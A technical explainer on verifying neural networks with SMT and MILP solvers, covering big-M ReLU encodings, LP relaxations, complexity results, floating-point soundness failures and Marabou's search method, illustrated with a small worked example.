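# Neural-network verification with SMT and MILP solvers: how activation functions are encoded and what the encoding costs

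## The verification problem and the solvers that decide it

Neural-network verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained network can and cannot output. Testing runs the network on individual inputs, while a verifier takes a set of inputs, usually infinite, and either proves that the output stays within a stated limit for all of them or finds an input that breaks the limit. The methods come from software and hardware verification, and many verifiers use general-purpose solvers from logic and optimisation for part of the work.

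A feed-forward network applies a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector (together, an affine map), then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to each entry of the result. The most common activation in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Verification starts after training, so the weights are constants. An instance of the problem consists of the network, a set of allowed inputs, a property of the output and, in practice, a time limit. The problem is to decide whether any allowed input gives an output that violates the property.

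Verifiers usually check local robustness, which means that a tiny change to the input should not change the network's answer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains that this modest property is used because nobody can write a formula for "this image shows a cat", which a proof that an image classifier is correct would need, whereas robustness is easy to state formally. For a scanned handwritten 7, stored as grey values between 0 and 1, the allowed inputs could be all images that differ from it by at most 0.1 in each pixel. The network computes ten scores, one per digit, and answers with the digit that scores highest. It is robust at this image if the score for 7 stays above the other nine for every allowed image. An allowed image that breaks this condition is called an adversarial example.

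### A network small enough for pencil and paper

Let two inputs, x1 and x2, range over [−1, 1]. The hidden layer computes s = x1 + x2 and t = x1 − x2 and applies a ReLU to each, so that a = ReLU(s) and b = ReLU(t). The output is y = a + b, and the property is y ≤ 2.5. (Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use the same first layer and the same input square for their running example, with a second hidden layer on top.)

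The exact answer takes a few lines. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2,

a + b = (s + t)/2 + (|s| + |t|)/2.

The first term is x1. For the second, one of |x1 + x2| and |x1 − x2| equals |x1| + |x2| and the other equals the difference between |x1| and |x2|, so they add up to twice the larger of the two. Hence

a + b = max(|x1|, |x2|) + x1.

Neither term exceeds 1 on the square and both equal 1 when x1 = 1, so the true maximum of y is 2 and the property holds by a margin of 0.5. A second output, y' = a + b − x1, equals max(|x1|, |x2|). Its true maximum is 1, which it reaches along the entire edge of the square.

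Both s and t range over exactly [−2, 2]. The pre-activation bounds of a neuron, l and u, are proven lower and upper limits on the input to its activation, such as −2 and 2 here. A ReLU neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, meaning that either of its two linear pieces may apply. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron is stable and behaves as a linear function, which causes no difficulty. Both neurons here are unstable, and the signs of s and t divide the square into four regions. The network is linear on each region.

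| Signs | Region | y | Maximum of y | y' | Maximum of y' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s ≥ 0, t ≥ 0 | x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 2·x1 | 2 | x1 | 1 |
| s ≥ 0, t ≤ 0 | x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 + x2 | 2 | x2 | 1 |
| s ≤ 0, t ≥ 0 | −x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 − x2 | 2 | −x2 | 1 |
| s ≤ 0, t ≤ 0 | −x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 0 | 0 | −x1 | 1 |

Two unstable neurons give four cases. Three hundred give up to 2^300 of them, about 2 × 10^90.

### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

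If a verifier bounds a and b separately, each is at most 2, so it derives y ≤ 4. This bound is correct but too loose to determine whether y ≤ 2.5, so the verifier has to return "unknown". The bound is loose because it allows a and b to both reach 2 at the same input, which is impossible because s + t = 2·x1 never exceeds 2.

Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, take their definitions from logic, where a proof method is sound if everything it proves is true and complete if it can prove everything that is true. For verifiers, sound usually means that the verifier never certifies a property that fails, and complete means that it decides every instance given enough time. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown", but any property it proves does hold.

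*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) shows how much the difference between complete and incomplete verifiers matters. For one classifier of handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, a strong attack made the network fail on 4.11% of the test images. An attack proves nothing about the images it fails to break. The best earlier incomplete verifier could guarantee only that the failure rate was at most 5.82%. The paper's complete verifier settled every image and found a rate of 4.38%.

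The word "complete" needs two qualifications. First, Tjeng and colleagues point out that under a time limit (1,200 seconds in most of their runs) a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one, since it resolves only some of the instances, though the user can get more answers by allowing more time. Second, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, ran their solver in floating point because exact fractions are at least ten times slower. They monitored the rounding error and repaired it when it grew, but they say this does not guarantee soundness, so the theorem covers the algorithm but not the floating-point program.

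### Four pieces of machinery

A linear program (LP) maximizes or minimizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The points that satisfy the inequalities form a convex region with flat sides, and some algorithms find the optimum in polynomial time. The simplex method, the usual choice here, moves from corner to corner of this region and is fast in practice but not in the worst case. An LP cannot represent a network with unstable ReLUs because the graph of the ReLU has a bend. The points (−2, 0) and (2, 2) lie on that graph but their midpoint (0, 1) does not, and a convex region that contains two points must also contain their midpoint.

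A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an LP in which some variables must be integers. For each ReLU, one variable restricted to 0 or 1 encodes which piece applies, and a few inequalities built from l and u enforce that piece. Dropping the integer requirement gives the LP relaxation. Its feasible region contains every true behaviour of the network and some impossible ones, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum. If that bound is at most 2.5 in the small example, the proof is complete.

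A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a logical formula has a solution, for example over the real numbers. Its Boolean engine chooses between alternatives such as "s ≥ 0 and a = s" or "s ≤ 0 and a = 0", and its theory solver checks whether the chosen constraints are consistent. If they are not, the engine backtracks, and conflict analysis can often undo several choices at once. To verify a property, the user asserts its negation, here y > 2.5. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the property holds, and any solution is a counterexample.

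Most of these methods search by branch and bound. They compute a bound for the whole instance, stop if it proves the property, and otherwise split the instance in two and repeat on each half. Each subproblem is a node of the search tree. In the small example, with a and b bounded separately, the bound at the root is 4, which is too weak to prove the property. The first split is on the sign of s. Where s ≤ 0, a = 0 and y = b ≤ 2, which proves the property for that half. Where s ≥ 0, the bound is still 4, so a second split is needed, on the sign of t. The output is then s when t ≤ 0 and 2·x1 when t ≥ 0, and both are at most 2. The full tree has five nodes. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also classify SMT-based verifiers as branch-and-bound methods, and describe others that split the input region instead of the neurons.

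Pulina and Tacchella (2010) were the first to apply these tools to networks, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. They replaced smooth activations with piecewise linear approximations, passed the result to an off-the-shelf SMT solver, and refined the approximation whenever the counterexample was spurious. Katz and colleagues report that the method could handle at most 20 hidden nodes. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-wise Linear Feed-forward Neural Networks*, contributed the convex relaxation of the ReLU that a MILP solver also obtains when it drops the integer requirement.

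In the same year, Katz and colleagues built the ReLU directly into an SMT solver called Reluplex, the predecessor of Marabou. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft made up of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Reluplex solved all eight of a set of deliberately simple queries with a four-hour limit. Gurobi, a commercial LP and MILP solver, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the rest. Of four general SMT solvers, two solved none of the queries and two solved two each.

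Mixed-integer solvers later did better. Tjeng and colleagues reported a MILP verifier two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest adversarial change to a digit image. The Reluplex timings came from another group's paper, so the exact ratio deserves some caution. They also ran their verifier on a network of 107,496 units and hit the time limit on 0.31% of the samples. The tasks differ from ACAS Xu, where the input regions can be large, but their experiments suggest that the encoding and the bounds used in it were the main reason for the speed.

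### NP-complete, and what follows

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete. A proposed violation of reasonable size can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time on every instance, and an algorithm that did could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) agreed with the result but found flaws in both halves of the proof.

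Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is in NP because one can guess a violating input and run the network on it, but they didn't show that a violating input with a short description exists. Guessing which linear piece each activation uses fixes this, because the remaining problem is an LP, and LPs with rational coefficients have solutions of polynomial size. The NP-hardness proof translates a logical formula into a network and needs a small subnetwork that forces each input to be near 0 or 1. The original subnetwork also accepted every value in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

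Running the network once is enough to check a counterexample, but there is generally no short proof that none exists unless NP = coNP, which few expect.

The problem remains hard under several restrictions on the network. Sälzer and Lange show that it is hard even with one hidden layer and one output. It also remains hard with few inputs. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, and a verifier could check them all. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that no algorithm is essentially faster than this in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (roughly, that satisfiability of logical formulas needs exponential time).

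*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026), a technical report, shows that hard cases of exact verification can survive small random changes to a network's parameters. Under a standard complexity assumption, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network after independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2^−11 is added to each weight and bias. Under this noise model, then, the hardness does not depend on exact coincidences among the weights. The simplex method's bad cases, by contrast, disappear under slight random noise. Soltanalian notes that the result does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

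Individual verification problems are often easier than the worst case. Worst-case theorems rule out an algorithm that is fast on every problem, but they are little help in predicting the difficulty of a given network and a small input region. A corollary in Sälzer and Lange suggests that difficulty depends on the number of piecewise linear neurons, since the problem becomes polynomial when that number has a fixed limit. Stable neurons are linear, so they don't count toward the limit. Tjeng and colleagues measured two networks of identical design with 4,804 ReLUs each. The one with about 121 unstable neurons per image took 3.5 seconds on average, and the one with 546 took 136 seconds. A third network had ten times as many ReLUs, of which 312 were unstable, and took 46 seconds. The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully determine the time, however. A network with only 500 ReLUs, 298 of them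 unstable, took 312 seconds, and the verifier could not rule out any wrong labels for it in advance.

Reluplex proved one property on 41 ACAS Xu networks with 1,522,384 splits in total, or about 37,000 per network, far below the theoretical maximum of 2^300. It timed out on the other four networks.

### Nodes times time per node

For any solver that works by branch and bound,

solve time ≈ number of nodes × average time per node.

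This is close to a definition, but it is useful because an encoding affects both factors, often in opposite directions. A tighter encoding gives better bounds, so the search discards subproblems sooner and the tree shrinks. But it usually needs more variables or inequalities, so each node takes longer. In the small example, a method that proves y ≤ 2.5 at the root replaces five nodes with one, and it is worth using only if that node takes less time than the original five together.

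With the encoding and the solver held fixed, the node count should drive the time, and in the published ACAS Xu results it mostly does. Dividing time by splits gives between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds per split in nine of the ten groups of solved instances, while the number of splits varies more than sixtyfold. (The exception, a single network, comes out at 0.005 seconds, and Katz and colleagues do not explain it.)

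Tjeng and colleagues varied the encoding instead. With separate bounds l and u for each neuron, their normal encoding, the solver explored 1.91 nodes and took 0.08 seconds on average. When they replaced each pair of bounds with one symmetric constant, the larger of −l and u, the averages rose to 1,279 nodes and 133 seconds. The number of nodes grew about 670-fold and the time per node only about two and a half times, so nearly all of the slowdown came from extra search.

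The identity leaves out the time the verifier spends computing l and u before the search starts. In the same experiment, this took 3.44 of the normal version's 3.52 seconds. With the search down to two nodes, an even tighter encoding could save almost no time. A tighter encoding does not always make each node slower to solve. Better constants leave the number of inequalities in the LP unchanged, and here the nodes became faster to solve as well as fewer. The trade-off begins when tightening the encoding requires extra variables or inequalities, which the solver then has to handle in every LP in the tree.

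## Encoding ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations as mixed-integer constraints

The standard mixed-integer encoding of an unstable ReLU uses one binary variable and four linear inequalities. It is called a big-M encoding, after the large constant M that switches off an inequality when it should not apply. Tjeng and colleagues built their verifier, MIPVerify, around it. According to *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026), it is still the most popular formulation for optimisation problems that contain a ReLU network.

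### The four inequalities

Let z be the number that enters the activation, h its output, and l < 0 < u the pre-activation bounds. The binary variable δ records which piece of the ReLU applies. The constraints are

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·δ
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

Checking both values of δ shows that these inequalities are exact. If δ = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, which together with h ≥ 0 gives h = 0. Then h ≥ z gives z ≤ 0, which is the inactive piece, and the fourth inequality reduces to z ≥ l, which always holds. If δ = 1, the fourth inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. Then h ≥ 0 gives z ≥ 0, which is the active piece, and the third inequality reduces to z ≤ u.

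Every solution therefore lies on the graph of the ReLU. Conversely, every point of the graph between l and u satisfies the constraints, with δ = 0 for negative z, δ = 1 for positive z and either value at z = 0. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves both directions and shows that this encoding and the either-or formula of an SMT solver have a solution in exactly the same cases. The SMT formula needs no bounds, but the big-M encoding needs correct ones. If z could fall below l, the constraints would exclude the inputs that cause this, and the verifier might certify a property that fails.

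A stable neuron needs no binary variable. If l ≥ 0, the equation h = z describes it completely, and if u ≤ 0, the equation is h = 0.

For a network with d inputs and n ReLU neurons, of which k are unstable, the direct encoding has 2n continuous variables besides the inputs (one z and one h per neuron), k binary variables, n equations for the affine maps, n − k equations for the stable neurons and 4k inequalities. The solver can eliminate the equations by substitution, which leaves d + k continuous variables, k binary variables and 4k inequalities, plus the input bounds and the negated property. After substitution, the small example from the previous section has four continuous variables, two binary variables and eight inequalities.

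In practice, k can be a small fraction of n. In Tjeng and colleagues' network of 107,496 units, an average of 96,122 were always active and 9,468 always inactive for images near a given test image, so fewer than 2% needed a binary variable.

Convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are affine, as is batch normalisation after training, so they add no binary variables. To find the smallest input change that fools the network, the solver minimises the size of that change. Measuring size by the largest change to any pixel, or by the sum of the absolute changes, adds only continuous variables. Euclidean distance makes the objective quadratic, so it requires a mixed-integer quadratic solver.

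### Relaxing the binary gives the triangle

The LP relaxation lets δ take any value from 0 to 1. To find out which pairs (z, h) remain possible, eliminate δ. The third inequality gives a lower limit,

δ ≥ h/u,

and the fourth, because −l is positive, gives an upper limit,

δ ≤ (z − l − h)/(−l).

A suitable δ can exist only if the lower limit does not exceed the upper one. Multiplying h/u ≤ (z − l − h)/(−l) by the positive number −l·u and collecting the terms in h gives

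h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, it encloses a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Every point in the triangle is feasible, since δ = h/u satisfies all the constraints. No smaller convex region contains the ReLU graph, because all three corners lie on it. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) calls the equivalence a folklore result and proves it directly.

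The triangle is the best convex description when z is treated as a single number known only to lie between l and u. Tjeng and colleagues point out that z is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, and that bounds on those outputs allow further valid inequalities. Tighter encodings of a neuron start from these inequalities.

The size of the triangle depends on l and u. At z = 0, where the true output is 0, it reaches up to −l·u/(u − l). In the small example, a = ReLU(s) and b = ReLU(t) with s = x1 + x2 and t = x1 − x2, and the output is y = a + b. Suppose the verifier has only the loose bounds l = −10 and u = 10. Then a ≤ (s + 10)/2 and b ≤ (t + 10)/2, so

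y ≤ (s + t)/2 + 10 = x1 + 10 ≤ 11.

With the exact bounds l = −2 and u = 2, the same calculation gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3. The relaxation attains both maxima, for instance at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, but the true maximum is 2.

Neither relaxation proves y ≤ 2.5 at the root, but the exact bounds still give a smaller search tree. If the solver first splits on the sign of s, then y = b in the half with s ≤ 0. The exact bounds give b ≤ (t + 2)/2 ≤ 2 there, which closes that half. The loose bounds give only b ≤ 6, so the solver must also split on t. The other half needs a second split with either set of bounds. The tree therefore has five nodes with the exact bounds and seven with the loose ones, and the LPs are the same size in both trees.

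The effect is much larger on a real network. Tjeng and colleagues computed l and u once for all possible images instead of separately for the images near each test image. Reusing the bounds cut the time spent computing them from 3.44 to 1.49 seconds per image. But the search grew from 1.91 to 650 nodes on average, and the total time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

A verifier can also give binary variables to only some unstable neurons and keep the triangle relaxations for the rest, which makes it incomplete. Liao and colleagues did this because the full encoding performed poorly on networks not trained for easy verification. On a digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs, the full encoding verified 40% of the images with a limit of 10,000 seconds each, although attack results suggested that up to 90% might be robust. Their method runs α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that doesn't use an LP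 solver, for a short time and then solves many small MILPs, each with a few well-chosen binary variables. It left 8 to 15% of the images undecided on their hard networks, compared with 20 to 58% for α,β-CROWN alone with a limit of 2,000 seconds.

### Leaky ReLU, absolute value, sign and max pooling

The leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope α instead of replacing them with zero, so it equals max(αz, z) with 0 < α < 1. The absolute value is max(−z, z), the same expression with α = −1, and the ordinary ReLU is the case α = 0. All three satisfy

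max(αz, z) = αz + (1 − α)·ReLU(z).

One binary variable is therefore enough for each. The inequalities are h ≥ αz, h ≥ z, h ≤ αz + (1 − α)·u·δ and h ≤ z − (1 − α)·l·(1 − δ). The proof is the same as for the ReLU, with αz in place of 0.

The sign function, which some heavily compressed networks use as their activation, jumps from −1 to 1 at z = 0. Its output is h = 2δ − 1, with the constraints z ≥ l·(1 − δ) and z ≤ u·δ. A MILP cannot express a strict inequality such as z < 0, so these constraints allow both outputs at z = 0. This can produce a false counterexample but not a false proof. If z is always an integer, the constraint z ≤ −1 + (u + 1)·δ rules out the incorrect output.

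Max pooling outputs the largest of m inputs v1, …, vm. Tjeng and colleagues use one binary variable δi per input and require that the δi add up to 1. For each i they add h ≥ vi and

h ≤ vi + (1 − δi)·(Ui − li),

where li is the lower bound of vi and Ui the largest upper bound among the other inputs. If δi = 1, the two inequalities give h = vi. If δi = 0, the right-hand side is at least Ui, and the inequality has no effect. An input whose upper bound does not exceed the largest of the lower bounds can never determine the maximum, so the verifier drops it before the search.

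| Function | Output | Binary variables | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 1 | 4 inequalities |
| Leaky ReLU | max(αz, z) | 1 | 4 inequalities |
| Absolute value | max(−z, z) | 1 | 4 inequalities |
| Sign | −1 or 1 | 1 | 1 equation, 2 inequalities |
| Max pooling over m inputs | largest input | m (m − 1 of them free) | 1 equation, 2m inequalities |

MIPVerify also uses the maximum encoding at the output, since a classifier fails when the highest score among the wrong classes exceeds the correct class's score. Ruling out wrong classes before the search saves a good deal of time. The verifier ruled out an average of 6.6 of the nine wrong digits for the digit classifier that took 3.5 seconds per image, but 3.1 for the network of identical design that took 136 seconds.

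### Indicator constraints

Many MILP solvers accept conditional constraints without any M. For a ReLU, the user keeps h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z and adds two indicator constraints, "if δ = 0 then h ≤ 0" and "if δ = 1 then h ≤ z". When the solver fixes δ, it enforces the constraint for that value.

The drawback of indicators is that they put no upper limit on h until the solver fixes δ. In the small example, a and b could then grow without limit, and the LP at the root would give no bound on y. A solver can avoid this by adding big-M inequalities internally, but it needs l and u to do so. *Numerical accuracy*, in the documentation of the modelling system AMPL, describes native indicators as usually numerically stable, and the big-M version as a way to obtain a continuous relaxation that speeds up the solution. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* similarly advises that indicators may give more accurate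 solutions when the bounds can't be tightened, but often increase processing time. A neural-network verifier usually has finite bounds for every neuron, so the big-M encoding is the natural choice unless those bounds are very large.

### Tolerances and the size of M

MILP solvers compute in floating point and accept small violations. By default, Gurobi accepts a value for an integer variable if it is within 10^−5 of an integer, and treats a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by at most 10^−6. If a neuron has u = 10^6 and a lower bound of similar size, the solver may set δ = 10^−5 and count it as 0. The inequality h ≤ u·δ then permits an output of 10 from a neuron that should output 0. With u = 10^3 the error is at most 0.01, and with the exact bound u = 2 from the small example it is at most 0.00002.

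Bounds of a million are plausible. Plate and colleagues warn that the constants may grow exponentially with the number of layers. If simple interval bounds widen tenfold per layer, they reach a million after six layers. AMPL recommends bounds within ±10^4 and sets the limit at the reciprocal of the integrality tolerance, which is 10^5 with Gurobi's default.

An error of this kind enlarges the set of solutions, so it usually produces a false counterexample. The verifier can detect this by running the network on the proposed input, but the query then remains unresolved. False proofs are more serious, and can occur when rounding in the LP solver or in the computation of l and u excludes a behaviour the network actually has.

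An example in Gurobi's documentation shows how this could happen. The developers took an LP and rescaled its variables at random, which changes the units but not the problem. With factors of up to 10^7, the solver found the right optimum but needed 16,200 simplex iterations instead of 1,022. With factors of up to 10^8, it stopped almost at once and reported that the problem was "infeasible or unbounded". A verifier that treated this answer as infeasibility would have taken it as proof that the property holds. The developers do not consider the result a bug, and an older Gurobi manual acknowledges that the solver cannot prove mathematically that a mixed-integer solution is optimal.

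Very small weights can add to the problem because they widen the range of coefficients. In one digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of second-layer weights to zero. The mean verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of timeouts from 16% to 3%, while the error on unmodified test images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. They suggest two reasons, a smaller program and better numerical conditioning, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

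### Wrong verdicts in practice

Floating-point errors have led verifiers to certify networks that fail. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for adversarial examples in regions that MIPVerify had certified as free of them. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five standard implementations of the convolution step, and found an adversarial example in 82 of the 320 cases. Of those 82 cases, 66 came from the colour-image dataset and 32 used the fastest convolution algorithm, which also has the largest rounding errors.

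The search chose images on which the network was only just robust, so these numbers are not an error rate for ordinary use. On such images, a discrepancy in the seventh decimal place can change the answer. CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, certified none of these images because its looser bounds acted as a safety margin. But that margin is accidental, and Jia and Rinard also produced wrong certificates from CROWN when they chose the network as well as the input.

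Rounding errors arise both in the verifier and in the computer that runs the network. Even a verifier with exact arithmetic would prove a statement about a network that computes with real numbers, while deployed networks compute with finite precision. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. For example, in double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. The order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

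Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested whether verifiers detect behaviour that depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. They modified a digit classifier to behave this way, and its accuracy dropped from 98.11% to 0.11% under the conditions that triggered the change. They then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on several such networks. Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two networks. The eight included MIPVerify, versions of CROWN, and methods that round every bound outwards to allow for their own errors. The paper also reports results for an earlier attack that targeted rounding inside the verifier and misled only tools that use numerical optimisation, including MIPVerify.

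Such networks do not arise by accident, so the experiment has little relevance to a network that its owner has trained and verified. It matters when the network comes from someone the user doesn't trust, which is also when a formal certificate would be most valuable.

### Remedies

The measure with the least overhead is to reduce M by computing better bounds, which also shrinks the search tree. Users can also tighten the tolerances or choose a setting that makes the solver calculate more carefully, partly in quadruple precision, although Gurobi's *Solver Parameters to Manage Numerical Issues* warns that this can affect performance. These steps make errors rarer but don't rule them out. The same is true of verifying a slightly larger region than necessary, such as changes of 0.1 per pixel to claim robustness to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this as a guarantee because the true error can be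 much larger for some networks.

Exact rational arithmetic would remove rounding from the verifier, but Jia and Rinard argue that exact MILP solvers are probably too slow for networks, that l and u would also have to be computed exactly, and that the result would hold only for a network that itself runs in exact arithmetic. They consider it more feasible to round every step in the safe direction, but the analysis then has to match the way the deployed network computes. Another option is to change the network so that its weights and activations are multiples of fixed step sizes. If the product of the two steps is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple of that product recovers the exact value. Binarised networks are an extreme case, and verifiers for them can be both sound and complete.

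One can also verify the program that runs the network instead of an idealised model of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies this approach and notes that earlier attempts with software verifiers had mixed results and that the tools scale poorly to large networks.

With checkable certificates, we can keep the fast solver and verify its answer afterwards. If a system of linear inequalities has no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees a short proof. We can multiply the inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers and add them so that the variables cancel, which leaves a false statement such as 0 ≤ −0.5. In the small example, three subproblems cover all cases, and we assume y ≥ 2.5 in each.

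| Subproblem | Inequalities to add to y ≥ 2.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| s ≤ 0, so y = b | b ≤ (t + 2)/2; half of x1 ≤ 1; half of −x2 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| s ≥ 0, t ≤ 0, so y = x1 + x2 | x1 ≤ 1; x2 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| s ≥ 0, t ≥ 0, so y = 2·x1 | twice x1 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

The multipliers are fractions, so a small program can check the sums exactly without trusting the solver that found them. Gokavarapu extends the idea to the steps before the search, using a similar certificate to show that a bound l or u follows from the other constraints. The proof then doesn't rely on unchecked bounds. He also proves that an infeasible program with d variables always has a certificate with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, so each certificate stays small. The complete proof still needs one for every subproblem that the search closes, which can be tens of thousands for a network like those in ACAS Xu. A solver's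 floating-point multipliers rarely cancel the variables exactly, so the verifier has to convert them into fractions that do. Marabou can produce proofs based on the same lemma.

These certificates still apply to the network as computed in real arithmetic. Szász and colleagues expect sound verification of deployed networks to require strong assumptions about the machine. If the machine always performs the same operations in the same order, bound propagation that uses the same order, precision and rounding rules is also sound for the deployed network.

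## How Marabou encodes and searches

The big-M encoding puts the choice between the two pieces of a ReLU inside the linear program. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, keeps that choice outside it. Its simplex engine solves the linear part of a query, and a separate search procedure handles the activations, choosing pieces only when necessary. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which supports more than ten kinds of nonlinear constraint, up from two in the first release, the ReLU and the maximum.

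### Equations, bounds and a list of activations

Marabou stores a query as a system of linear equations, a lower and an upper bound for every variable, and a list of activation constraints. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) write this as a tuple ⟨x, A, l, u, R⟩. Marabou searches for values of the variables x that satisfy A·x = 0, lie between l and u, and obey every constraint in R, such as h = ReLU(z).

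The preprocessor also adds one auxiliary variable per ReLU, equal to the output minus the input. In the small example, where a = ReLU(s) and b = ReLU(t), let p and q be the auxiliary variables. The equations are

- x1 + x2 − s = 0
- x1 − x2 − t = 0
- a + b − y = 0
- a − s − p = 0
- b − t − q = 0

The inputs lie between −1 and 1, s and t between −2 and 2, and a and b between 0 and 2. The auxiliary variables lie between 0 and 4, the largest ReLU output minus the smallest ReLU input. This upper bound is loose, since the true maximum of p is 2. The property is y ≤ 2.5, and the query encodes its negation as the bound y ≥ 2.5. R contains the two ReLU constraints.

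The bounds a ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0 are two of the four big-M inequalities, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Marabou's encoding has no binary variable, and the list R replaces the other two inequalities.

With the auxiliary variable p, splitting on a neuron takes little computation because it changes only bounds. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so p = a − s is at least 0, and it equals 0 exactly when the neuron is active. To make the first neuron active, Marabou sets s ≥ 0 and p ≤ 0, which forces a = s. To make it inactive, Marabou sets s ≤ 0 and a ≤ 0.

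Without p, the active case would need a new equation, a = s. The simplex method keeps its equations in a solved form called a tableau, which expresses some variables in terms of the others. Adding an equation forces the solver to recompute the tableau from scratch. The solver stores bounds separately, so it can tighten them at a split and restore them when it backtracks with little change to the tableau. Wu and colleagues measured a reduction of over 50% in the simplex engine's runtime. Memory use also fell sharply, because Marabou no longer saves the whole tableau at every split.

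The preprocessor adds one extra variable and one extra equation per ReLU, which makes the linear program larger but each node faster to solve. The same method works for other piecewise-linear functions. For y = max(v1, v2), the preprocessor adds non-negative variables equal to y − v1 and y − v2, and each branch of the split sets one of them to zero.

### Repairing violated ReLUs

At each node, Marabou first solves the linear part, ignoring R. If there is no solution, Marabou closes the node. If the solution also satisfies R, it is a counterexample. Usually there is a solution, but it violates R. In the small example, simplex might return x1 = 1, x2 = 0, s = t = 1, a = b = 1.5 and y = 3. This satisfies all the equations and bounds but violates R, because ReLU(1) is 1, not 1.5.

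Reluplex tried to repair such a solution one neuron at a time. Lowering a to 1 fixes the first ReLU and reduces y to 2.5, which is still allowed. Lowering b to 1 fixes the second but reduces y to 2, which violates its bound. Simplex must then raise y again, which it can only do by changing a or b and violating a ReLU constraint. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, point out that repairs and LP calls can alternate like this without converging, and that only a split ends the cycle.

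### DeepSoI

Their replacement, DeepSoI, measures how badly a solution violates all the ReLUs together and tries to reduce the total. The error of one ReLU is

min(h − z, h).

The term h − z is the error if the neuron should be active, and h is the error if it should be inactive. Neither term is negative inside the triangle relaxation, so the sum over all neurons is zero only if every ReLU constraint holds. In the solution above, each neuron has an error of min(0.5, 1.5) = 0.5, and the total is 1.

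An LP solver can't minimise this sum directly because the minimum of two linear functions is concave. But if DeepSoI fixes one of the two terms for every neuron, the sum becomes linear and the LP solver can minimise it over the relaxation. Each choice of terms is called a phase pattern. The small example has four of them:

| Term for the first neuron | Term for the second neuron | Sum | Smallest value when y ≥ 2.5 |
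|---|---|---|---|
| a − s | b − t | y − 2·x1 | 0.5 |
| a − s | b | y − s | 0.5 |
| a | b − t | y − t | 0.5 |
| a | b | y | 2.5 |

No pattern reaches zero, so there is no counterexample. If the property had been y ≤ 1.9, which is false, the first pattern would have reached zero, for instance at x1 = 0.95 and x2 = 0. The search would then have found a true counterexample without splitting.

With k neurons there are 2^k patterns, so DeepSoI samples them at random using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The algorithm moves from one pattern to another, favouring those with a lower cost but sometimes accepting a higher one to escape a local minimum. DeepSoI stops when the cost reaches zero, when it has used up its budget, or when it has tried every pattern, which Wu and colleagues say generally can't be done for networks of any real size. It will eventually find a counterexample if one exists,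 but failing to find one within the budget doesn't prove that none exists, so Marabou then has to split.

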